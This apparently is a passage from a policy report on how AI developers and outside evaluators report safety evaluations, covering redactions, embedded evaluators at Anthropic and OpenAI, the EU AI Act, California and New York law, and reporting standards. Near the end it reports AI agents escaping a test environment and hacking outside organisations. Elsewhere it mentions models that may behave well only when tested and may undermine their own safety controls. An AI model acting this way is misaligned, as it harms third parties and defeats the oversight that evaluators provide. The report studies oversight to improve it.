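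These three reports were among the most detailed of their time, so they don't represent the whole industry in 2025. They are also now well out of date. Reed and colleagues thought that reports were becoming more detailed, and they recommended repeating the comparison for newer models. No comparable count appears to exist for late 2026, so it is unclear how many of the seven gaps remain. Basic omissions persist in other areas. For example, OpenAI didn't report how many questions its hallucination test for GPT-6 Astra contained.

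### Late, missing and changed reports

Some companies have released models before their safety reports, or without them. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its first model card about three weeks later, explaining that the March version was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying the model wasn't at the frontier of AI capabilities. Reed and colleagues also found that some companies had published no report for their flagship models.

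Outsiders can respond to a missing report by criticising the company in public or testing the released model themselves. But their tests can't replace the report, because outsiders usually can't run the model without its safeguards or find out what the company knew when it decided to release it.

Reports can also change after publication. In May 2026, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of a section in Anthropic's February risk report on the risk of catastrophe from models that automate AI research. The original review covered the report as Anthropic had supplied it, and the updated one accounted for revisions that METR expected in the public version. Both have an appendix on how they differ, and METR promised a further update if Anthropic's revisions materially affected its opinion. Readers therefore had a dated outside record of the change. METR had also seen material that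 readers hadn't, including five passages that Anthropic redacted from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

The public and private versions of a report can differ in more than the redacted passages. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

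The difference mattered because Anthropic was judging whether it had reached a warning level. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The dispute seems to depend on the same factor of two. A reader of the public report might have guessed that the true figure was 1.3 or 1.9, but couldn't have known that one of the main indicators was only 1.5% below the threshold. This became public because METR had read the private version and was allowed to write about it.

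### Reasons to withhold details

Companies leave details out of reports on dangerous capabilities mainly because those details could help attackers, contaminate tests or reveal methods to competitors.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes three levels of disclosure for biological tests, based on discussions among the industry body's member companies.

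| Tier | Who gets the information | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | General methods, main findings, full results on public benchmarks, limitations |
| 2 | Trusted governments, researchers and other developers | Full description of the threat, detailed methods, how testers enhanced the model |
| 3 | Only those who need it to reduce the risk | Exploitable weaknesses, training data, private test sets |

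The tier can depend on the result. For instance, a company would normally name the model it tested, but might keep the name private if the test revealed a serious weakness that the company hadn't fixed.

The proposal helps explain one of the gaps in the 2025 reports. It places details of elicitation in the second tier because they could show attackers how to draw out dangerous abilities. STREAM, by contrast, asks companies to publish as many of these details as they safely can. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that many experts want the details published. As a compromise, it suggests publishing how many hours the testers spent on elicitation or what kinds of tools the model had.

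The proposal places sample questions in the first tier as long as testers remove anything hazardous, so it doesn't justify omitting them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are all members of the forum, yet none of their three reports included a sample question. Publishing a single question would hardly contaminate a test, and a company can delete the sensitive parts and still show how difficult the task is and what kind of thinking it requires.

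Outsiders have more difficulty judging whether commercial secrecy justifies withholding information, because a competitor could learn something from almost any detail of a company's methods and the company has an interest in using this justification too broadly. A specific explanation of what the company would lose by disclosing the information deserves more weight than a general appeal to confidentiality.

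The forum also reports that some experts want more openness when a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. This seems right, because the public needs a description of how the model failed to check the claim, and that description is less likely to help an attacker if the model really lacks the ability. The company could reasonably withhold the test questions, which may still be hazardous or useful for testing a later model.

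### Attestations and Audit Cards

Under STREAM's scoring, a report loses no points for omitting a detail that is too sensitive to publish if the company confirms in the report that it shared the detail with an independent party, and that party provides a statement about it, called an attestation. In the example of the refused questions, the company could keep its methods for bypassing the safeguards secret while an outside evaluator confirmed that the methods worked and reported the resulting score.

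The value of such an attestation depends on how likely the evaluator would be to notice and report a false claim. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that a company's safety claim is correct. An evaluator with good access would endorse 95% of correct claims and 30% of incorrect ones. After its endorsement, the reader should put the chance that the claim is correct at

0.8 × 0.95 / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30) ≈ 93%

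An evaluator that had little access, or was reluctant to criticise the company, might endorse 80% of incorrect claims. The same calculation then gives only 83%. The two endorsements could be worded identically, so readers need to know what conditions the evaluator worked under.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a format for this information. An audit card covers six topics: who the evaluators are, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how the company selected and paid them, and who reviewed their work. It also explains the evaluators' choices, assumptions and limitations. The section on review includes a contact and a way to request corrections.

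Staufer and colleagues then scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on these nine points, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account. The average score was 0.86. Scores were highest for limitations (1.30) and what the evaluators had tested (1.25), and lowest for access (0.35) and selection and payment (0.15). Access and selection and payment are two of the things readers most need to know about when deciding how much to trust an attestation.

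Only three of the 20 reports included any information on how the company had chosen or paid its evaluators, and none of those three came from an outside evaluator. The reports by METR, Apollo Research (another evaluator of advanced models) and government AI institutes all scored zero on this point. The score measures disclosure, so a low score doesn't mean that these evaluators had a conflict of interest, and an evaluator that had one could get full marks by disclosing it clearly.

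Some evaluators have since adopted common rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of independent evaluators, publishes a standard called AEF-1 on access, conflicts of interest, independence and transparency. SecureBio, which helped to develop it, discloses its funding and which versions of a model it could test. Developers can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they may not redact unfavourable findings. If SecureBio removes something, it states whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions. It also publishes its own report alongside the developer's where disclosure is appropriate, and issues corrections if it finds errors or changes its mind.

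### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how weak an evaluator's right to publish used to be. METR worked under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. OpenAI could legally have stopped METR from publishing conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR reports that OpenAI's review did not change any of its conclusions, but it warned the public not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

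By the end of the year, both Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let evaluators work inside the company and publish under less restrictive terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started to receive "employee-like access". Six METR staff got company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require some redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

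In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, the interpretability company Goodfire, and Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory. Each works within an agreed scope. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its conditions in unusual detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
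| Access | Similar to an employee's, including internal tools | Selected models, evaluations and records; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Control of the report | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Transluce has editorial control |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require some | OpenAI can request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator may disclose about limits | Whether Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended significantly on them | Which access requests OpenAI declined, and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions |

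Transluce's assessment lasts six weeks from early December. Its staff can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish results about such models. OpenAI approves the staff who take part but doesn't pay them or Transluce. If the two sides disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can take the matter to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also receives the unredacted findings, so it can check whether OpenAI used redactions to hide something embarrassing, but the public still has to trust the committee.

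Apollo Research has a longer assignment at OpenAI. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own safety controls during training, testing or internal use. Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work.

These terms fall short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme as much more restrictive, and Transluce itself rejects the comparison. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and the choice of evaluators but thought that OpenAI was retreating from the promise. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with broader and deeper access in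 early 2027.

Anthropic's arrangement gives evaluators more access, but the public may not see more evidence. Three weeks after the October announcement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this information could help other developers move faster. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least knew roughly what was missing.

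A private review earlier in the year ended differently. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR private information for a joint pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies made no redactions important to its conclusions. Because METR publishes a statement about redactions with each assessment, readers can give the November assessment less weight as public evidence.

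Critics also question whether embedded evaluators are independent enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, September 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. It also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator. But METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold, which is some evidence that its staff are willing to criticise the company.

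Conflicts of interest may become a bigger problem as companies hire more evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled system for funding them. An evaluator with that much money at stake has a reason to avoid offending its client, so its reports should disclose who pays for what.

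### How far private review can replace publication

Even a very detailed model report isn't enough to assess some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before public release. By then, the company may have used earlier versions internally for months, and the risk may depend as much on its monitoring and procedures as on the model. Testing the final version also can't establish whether a model has learned in training to behave well only when it suspects a test. Evaluators need access to training records and internal systems to investigate this.

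Private review is also better for hazardous details, because a few vetted specialists can check them without informing attackers. But private review doesn't justify leaving ordinary details, such as the number of questions and runs, out of the public report.

Publication lets many more people look for mistakes and compare companies. An embedded team might miss an error that a specialist elsewhere would notice. Reed and colleagues, for example, noticed an error when they compared Google's results with experts' scores. Other experts would be especially useful where the evidence is ambiguous. METR notes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Transluce also thinks embedded assessments can supplement public transparency but can't replace it.

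In November 2026, the chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's assessment. METR had found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration, though this second estimate was very uncertain. In a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) declined on the company's behalf to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

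Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions, but the committee can't check whether both have misread the same evidence. If Anthropic won't share that evidence with Parliament, the company could show it to a second evaluator with no ties to METR. The committee could then compare two independent judgments, and the trade secrets would stay private.

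## What laws and regulators require of evaluation reports

When the House of Commons committee asked for METR's unredacted assessment, Anthropic declined. By contrast, the European Commission has been able to demand evaluation records from AI developers, and fine those that withhold them, since 2 August 2026. California requires large developers to publish summaries of some safety tests, and New York is due to do the same from January 2027. Officials get much more detail under the EU's rules than the state laws make public, but the public never sees it. None of these laws requires developers to test their models in the same way.

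### Documentation under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* explains which models these rules cover, based mainly on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A model generally counts as general-purpose from about 10²³ operations. Above 10²⁵, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of serious harm that could spread widely across the EU, and its developer has extra duties. The Commission is reviewing the higher threshold.

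Under *Article 53* of the EU AI Act, developers must keep up-to-date technical documentation that covers a model's testing and evaluation results, and give it to the Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request. They must also give companies that build products on the model a separate document about its capabilities and limitations. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from both documentation requirements unless the model poses systemic risk. The article doesn't require developers to publish either document, only a summary of the training data.

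*Annex XI*, in a copy hosted by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, sets the minimum contents. For a systemic-risk model, the developer must give a "detailed description of the evaluation strategies, including evaluation results", along with the criteria, the metrics and the method for finding limitations, and must describe any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The annex doesn't mention prompts, temperature, output limits or the number of attempts. An official could reasonably argue that a description without these details isn't detailed, though the developer could reply that the annex would have listed them if they were compulsory.

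Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The article doesn't name any protocol, so it doesn't ensure that results are comparable. One developer could run a well-known multiple-choice test of virology, another could have an agent plan laboratory work, and both could claim to comply.

Article 53 also lets the Commission set calculation methods that make documentation "comparable and verifiable". It specifically names training compute and energy use, but not test scores. The Commission has a separate power to amend the annex as technology changes, which it could use to add a list of settings.

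### The Code of Practice

Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary. A developer that signs can rely on the code to show that it complies with the act, while one that doesn't, such as Meta, has to show this another way.

Under the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, also on the Future of Life Institute's website, signatories write a Safety and Security Model Report for each systemic-risk model. Despite its name, this is a different document from the model report that a company publishes at launch, because it goes to the AI Office. It must include:

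- all evaluation results that help to explain the model's systemic risks
- what the tasks were, and how the developer ran and scored them
- how the developer elicited the model's best performance
- how the scores compare with human scores, and across model versions and settings
- at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- the access and resources that internal and outside evaluators had

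These requirements would fill several of the gaps that Reed and colleagues found in the public reports of spring 2025, none of which included a sample question or full details of elicitation. Random selection also stops a developer from choosing flattering examples, but five examples can miss a problem. For the earlier model that refused 15 of 100 questions, five random samples would include at least one refusal only 56% of the time, compared with about 97% for twenty samples. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and probably should whenever a low score is the main evidence that a model is safe.

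The developer must also explain why it considers the risks acceptable and when that explanation would no longer hold. It must update the report if something materially undermines the explanation, such as a serious incident or new tools that make the model more capable. For its most capable models, it must normally send an update at least every six months. Each update needs a version number, a date and a list of what changed and why. OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra, which changed several times in a day, had no such list.

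The AI Office receives the report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those that national security laws require. If the office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days later. Meanwhile, the developer must supply an interim version, which needs to include only the developer's reasons for proceeding and any material changes in the wider risks. The AI Office may therefore not see the detailed test results until about three weeks after the public starts using the model.

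The code may give the public very little information. Signatories have to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary need only describe the results at a high level, and it can leave out sensitive commercial information. The code is therefore much more useful to regulators than to buyers or researchers.

Even the full report is mostly free text. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' published accounts with the code's rule on elicitation. It lists, for example, flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and scores for the best of five attempts in some tests on weapons. These details are useful, but each developer chooses which ones to give and how to word them, so readers can't easily compare them.

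Much of the chapter covers topics that have little to do with evaluation reports, such as protecting the model from theft, internal responsibility for risks and reporting serious incidents. A developer could do all of these well and still document its tests badly.

### The Commission's powers

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three increasingly strong powers, including those in Articles 91 and 92. Under Article 91, the Commission can request a developer's documentation and additional information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. Under Article 92, the AI Office can test the model itself or have independent experts do so, with access through a programming interface or even to the source code. It can do so to check compliance if the documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk.

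Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to correct its documentation, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict or withdraw the model. It also lists the duties that the Commission can tell a developer to comply with. The list omits Article 55, which requires the evaluations, but includes Article 53, which covers their documentation. The Commission can therefore order a better report fairly directly.

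Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers as well as for breaking the main rules. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million if it sent a selective answer about its test settings.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. When releasing such a model, every developer must publish a report with basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must report on evaluations, by summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the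 extent to which outside evaluators took part.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, through means such as biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model that escapes its developer's control. The law's reporting duty does not cover tests of bias, factual accuracy or ordinary coding ability.

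The law doesn't define a summary, so a developer could meet the requirement with a few sentences in its system card. The developer can redact trade secrets or information whose release would endanger public safety. It must describe the nature of and reason for any redactions, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

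New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. The amended law's publication duties closely follow California's, and it sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

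The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure. This requirement would have addressed reproducibility more directly than anything in California's law, but the amended New York law appears to have dropped it.

| | EU AI Act | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
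|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Signatories' systemic-risk models | Above 10²⁶ operations; test summaries only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Similar to California |
| Evaluation details | Strategies, results, criteria, metrics, limitations | Also scoring, elicitation, comparisons and random samples | Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments, results and outsiders' role | Similar to California |
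| Format | Free text on listed topics | Free text on listed topics | Free text | Free text |
| Who sees it | Officials, on request | AI Office; sometimes a public summary | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions |
| Duty to update | Keep documentation current | After material changes, and normally every six months for top models | New report for a new or substantially modified model | Similar to California |
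| Power to demand more | Information requests and official testing | More samples on request | Mainly the attorney general's ordinary investigations | Ordinary investigations, plus oversight by the new office |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None of its own | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

### Testing the rules on one case

Suppose two developers report results from the same 100-question test of how well a model can help with biological weapons. Developer A's model scored 52%, with a plain prompt and one attempt per question. Developer B's model scored 64%, with a scaffold that could search the web, and B counted a question as correct if any of five attempts succeeded. B also tested an earlier version of its model than the one it released. An official who has only the two scores wants to know which model is more dangerous.

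In the EU, the official would start with the two Model Reports, which should explain how each developer elicited and scored its model's answers. If they don't, the Commission can request the missing settings under Article 91. The request must serve to assess compliance, so wanting to compare the models isn't enough. The official should be able to justify it, because the settings are directly relevant to whether each developer documented its evaluation properly and used state-of-the-art methods. The Commission could also request settings from a developer that hadn't signed the code, because the act itself requires developers to keep documentation.

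A developer can't supply a setting it never recorded, but it might still have the harness logs. If it has no records at all, the Commission has some evidence that the developer broke the documentation duty.

Obtaining the settings wouldn't make the scores comparable. Suppose B replies that its model scored 45% with one attempt per question. That puts B seven points behind A instead of 12 points ahead. But the margin of error for a difference between two tests of 100 questions is about 14 points, and B's score still comes from a different scaffold and an older version. The official would know that the original comparison was misleading, but still wouldn't know which model is more dangerous.

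The AI Office could use Article 92 to test both released models on the same questions, with the same prompt, scaffold and number of attempts. It should also test each model with a setup that suits it, because a scaffold that works well for one may hold the other back. The office could then compare the models under a common setup and at their best. Only this approach would produce comparable results, but it requires the office to replace the developers' tests with its own, which takes time, expertise and access to the models without their safeguards.

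An official in California would have much less information. SB 53 entitles the public to summaries, which can leave out the prompt, the scaffold and the number of attempts. A developer must keep the information it redacts from a published document, but this duty doesn't clearly cover settings that were never in the document.

The attorney general might have another route, because SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If A had counted refusals as wrong answers and presented the 52% as proof that its model lacked the knowledge, the attorney general could investigate and might obtain the test records. But the law protects statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The attorney general would also need grounds for suspicion, which a bare score rarely provides.

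New York's law will probably lead to the same result when it takes effect, unless the new office finds a way to require more. The bill of June 2025 would have helped the official reproduce each score, but the two developers could still have chosen different tests and settings.

### Enforcement so far

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had sent requests for information to some developers of the most advanced models. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked how the developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they act on outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

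In the known requests, the questions about outside evaluators come closest to covering evaluation reporting. The answers could be valuable, because the nine-point Audit Cards survey showed that evaluators' access is one of the details published reports most often omit. No account of these requests mentions prompts, scaffolds or other settings for particular scores.

In October, the first inquiries into named companies became public. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations during the summer. OpenAI's agent had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) adds that both companies had already handed over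 documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and used its legal power to send formal requests.

The European Commission has not yet opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that it could do so in December or January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

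These cases mainly concern containment and risk assessment, but a dispute over the act's research exemption could affect evaluation reporting. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers the incidents because they happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

If the lawyers are right, the Commission may find it hard to demand evaluation records for a model a company uses only for its own research. The exemption would probably matter less for a model on the market, because Article 53 expressly requires documentation of how the developer tested it. But Apollo Research and METR have both stressed that some of the most serious risks arise inside companies before release, and a broad exemption would put the records of tests from that stage out of the Commission's reach.

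New York has no requirements to enforce until January, and only California's attorney general can bring a case under SB 53.

### Federal bills in the United States

Congress has not passed a law requiring developers to report AI evaluations, but several bills would give the federal government a role. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) describes one that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced on 24 September. It would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce and set civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A single violation lasting a month could cost a developer about $7.5 million, far more than California's maximum for one violation.

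Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) covers three further proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before the release of an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

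These proposals are mainly about safety, and their effect on reporting would depend on the regulator's later rules. A regulator that has to approve a model can refuse until the company provides its evaluation settings, and an evaluator inside the company can look them up. Neither arrangement would help the public unless the regulator also published what it learned. Results would be more comparable if the government ran the same tests on every company's models.

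### Fixed formats or flexible duties

All the current laws impose a general duty to describe an evaluation adequately, rather than requiring a fixed format with a field for each important setting.

The first argument for a fixed format is that developers gain little from voluntary disclosure, so a mandatory list could produce disclosures that the market hasn't. Officials also wouldn't have to search through long reports, and software could flag an empty field as soon as a developer submitted its report. Under a general duty to provide a "detailed description", officials and developers may first have to argue about whether that includes the number of attempts.

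The burden on developers depends on what the law requires. Even a small company can easily copy settings from a log, but running a new evaluation takes far more time and money. The Code of Practice gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most model evaluations, and developers must also pay for staff and computing. Critics of a single long list of duties are often objecting to the expensive ones. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, objected to a draft of the code that would have given outside evaluators ample time, engineering support and computing budgets. It also proposed that developers update their reports only after major shifts in a model's risk. Neither point justifies leaving out the settings of a test that the developer has already run.

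Lawmakers can also exempt small developers, though each method has a drawback. The code lets smaller companies give less detail, so their reports may be the hardest to check. California's revenue threshold exempts start-ups completely, but a well-funded company with a very capable model and few sales wouldn't have to summarise its tests either. The EU's compute threshold could cover too many models. The chairs who drafted the code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to only about five to 15 companies, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years.

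Fixed lists can go out of date quickly. Evaluation Cards revised its list of required settings within months of its June 2026 audit. A volunteer project can make such changes quickly, but the Commission must follow a formal legal procedure to amend Annex XI. The code's chairs recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, which is slow when companies release new models every few weeks.

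It would be better for the law to require developers to report every setting that could materially change a score, and for a technical body to maintain the list of fields. Developers would have to report an important new setting even before the body had added it to the list. They could mark a field as irrelevant and explain why.

The hardest problem is that developers can formally comply while disclosing little. They can satisfy a general duty with confident prose about "state-of-the-art elicitation" and a fixed format with entries such as "unknown" or "various". The EU's experience with training data suggests that a template alone won't solve this. Developers must publish a summary of their training data on a form from the AI Office, but Euractiv reported that many had supplied only cursory information or none. The Commission eventually asked more than 30 companies about their compliance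 with copyright rules, including developers that hadn't published the form.

For the first year, the Commission couldn't fine anyone for ignoring the form, so the missing forms don't show that fixed formats fail. The missing forms were also easy to spot, which is an advantage over free text, because a vague paragraph about elicitation is much harder to identify as a violation.

The most useful rule would combine a short mandatory table of settings with free text for matters of judgement, such as why a test is relevant to a threat. Officials would get the complete version, and the public would get every setting that can be published without creating a security risk. Random checks of the entries against the harness logs would discourage false or empty answers. The AI Office would need enough specialists to carry out these checks. The code's chairs thought that the office's AI safety unit should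 grow to 100 people, within a team of 200 for the whole act.

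## Reporting standards and whether they work

The AI Act and the American state laws mostly let others decide which details an evaluation report should contain. Researchers, companies and government institutes have proposed answers, from short templates to guidance for professional testers. Nearly all are less than two years old, so there is little direct evidence that they improve reporting. Medicine has used reporting standards for much longer. Journals that endorse a checklist for clinical trials publish somewhat more complete reports than others. But when one journal simply asked authors to fill in a similar checklist for animal research, reporting hardly changed.

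### What the main proposals document

EvalCards comes closest to a template that a developer could complete when releasing a model. Dhar and colleagues designed a card with short tables for the model's inputs and outputs, the languages tested, and the results of capability and safety tests. Each result has a benchmark, a metric, and a score in one of two columns, "zero-shot" or "alternative prompting". The card also names any outside body that assessed the model's risks and has space for footnotes. Developers would put the card wherever people get the model, for example in a file called evalcard.md in its code repository. They would also provide a form for challenging a score, name the team that handles challenges, and publish deadlines for its replies.

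A benchmark's creators know things about it that the people who run it may not. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Meta, proposes a questionnaire of 27 questions about the benchmark itself. They cover who made the test and why, what it measures, where its data come from, how it marks answers, and how far readers can trust the results. Some answers are mandatory and others recommended. A factsheet for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, would describe a medium-sized test with fixed questions, but it wouldn't include any model's score or temperature setting. The creators could complete it once, and everyone who later ran the test could link to it.

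Unlike the similarly named EvalCards, Evaluation Cards uses software to fill in most of each record from existing sources. Reuel and colleagues chose this approach because few people had adopted documentation they had to write by hand. The system accepts partial records and gives no grades or pass marks. Its default view explains in plain language what a benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use. Researchers can switch to a technical view that adds details of the metric. One policy interviewee thought the system was better than other ways of reviewing results, and another praised the time it saved. The team has not yet tested systematically whether readers understand the cards.

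Two further documents give testers guidance but no form to complete. NIST released AI 800-2, its draft on automated benchmark tests, in January 2026. It covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on this draft for its July 2026 guidance for third-party evaluators. The guidance recommends preregistration, in which testers write and approve their plan before they start work on the model. Under the guidance, testers comparing models should always mark the answers in the same way, but may need to prompt the models differently to get each one's best performance. The guidance doesn't cover agents, tests of safeguards or the interpretation of results.

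AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for outside evaluators, has more in common with Audit Cards than with a list of settings.

| Proposal | What it documents | Who completes it | What it demands | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvalCards | One model's results | The developer | Benchmark, metric and prompting for each score, plus a way to complain | Three sample cards by its creators |
| Eval Factsheets | One benchmark or other test | The test's creators | 27 answers, some optional | Sample factsheets by its creators |
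| Evaluation Cards | Published results and their gaps | Mostly software | Nothing; it shows what is missing | A public website covering over 130,000 combinations |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Good practice for benchmark tests | Technical staff | Voluntary practices | Basis for the international guidance |
| International Network's guidance | Good practice for outside testers | Third-party evaluators | Records of versions, settings, changes and logs | Agreed by bodies from nine countries and the EU |
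| AEF-1 | The conditions of an outside evaluation | Third-party evaluators | Disclosure of access, funding and conflicts | SecureBio, which helped to write it |

NIST AI 800-2 still appears to be a draft. Comments closed on 31 March 2026, and the international guidance still linked to the initial draft in July. In early December, the NIST centre that wrote the draft listed no final version among its updates, though the list may be incomplete. NIST doesn't plan to publish the comments, so outsiders can't easily tell what is delaying the final version, but some commenters have released their own. In the *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), civil rights and civil society organisations welcomed the attempt to make evaluations more valid and reproducible. Princeton University researchers asked for more on whether agents perform consistently.

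The centre has meanwhile moved on to other subjects. In November, NIST opened comments on a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, and "uplift" is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do a task. Comments close in February 2027.

### One row of an EvalCard

Dhar and colleagues filled in a card for OLMo-2-1124-7B-Instruct, the open model whose uneven prompting they had noticed. For GSM8K, the card lists a score of 85.1, the metric "exact match", and the prompting method, which was eight worked examples with step-by-step reasoning. This is more than many leaderboards provide, but someone who wanted to rerun the test would still need much more information.

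| Detail | What the card gives | What a rerun still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Full name, with a release code | The exact files and their numerical precision |
| Items | "GSM8K" | The version and the number of questions |
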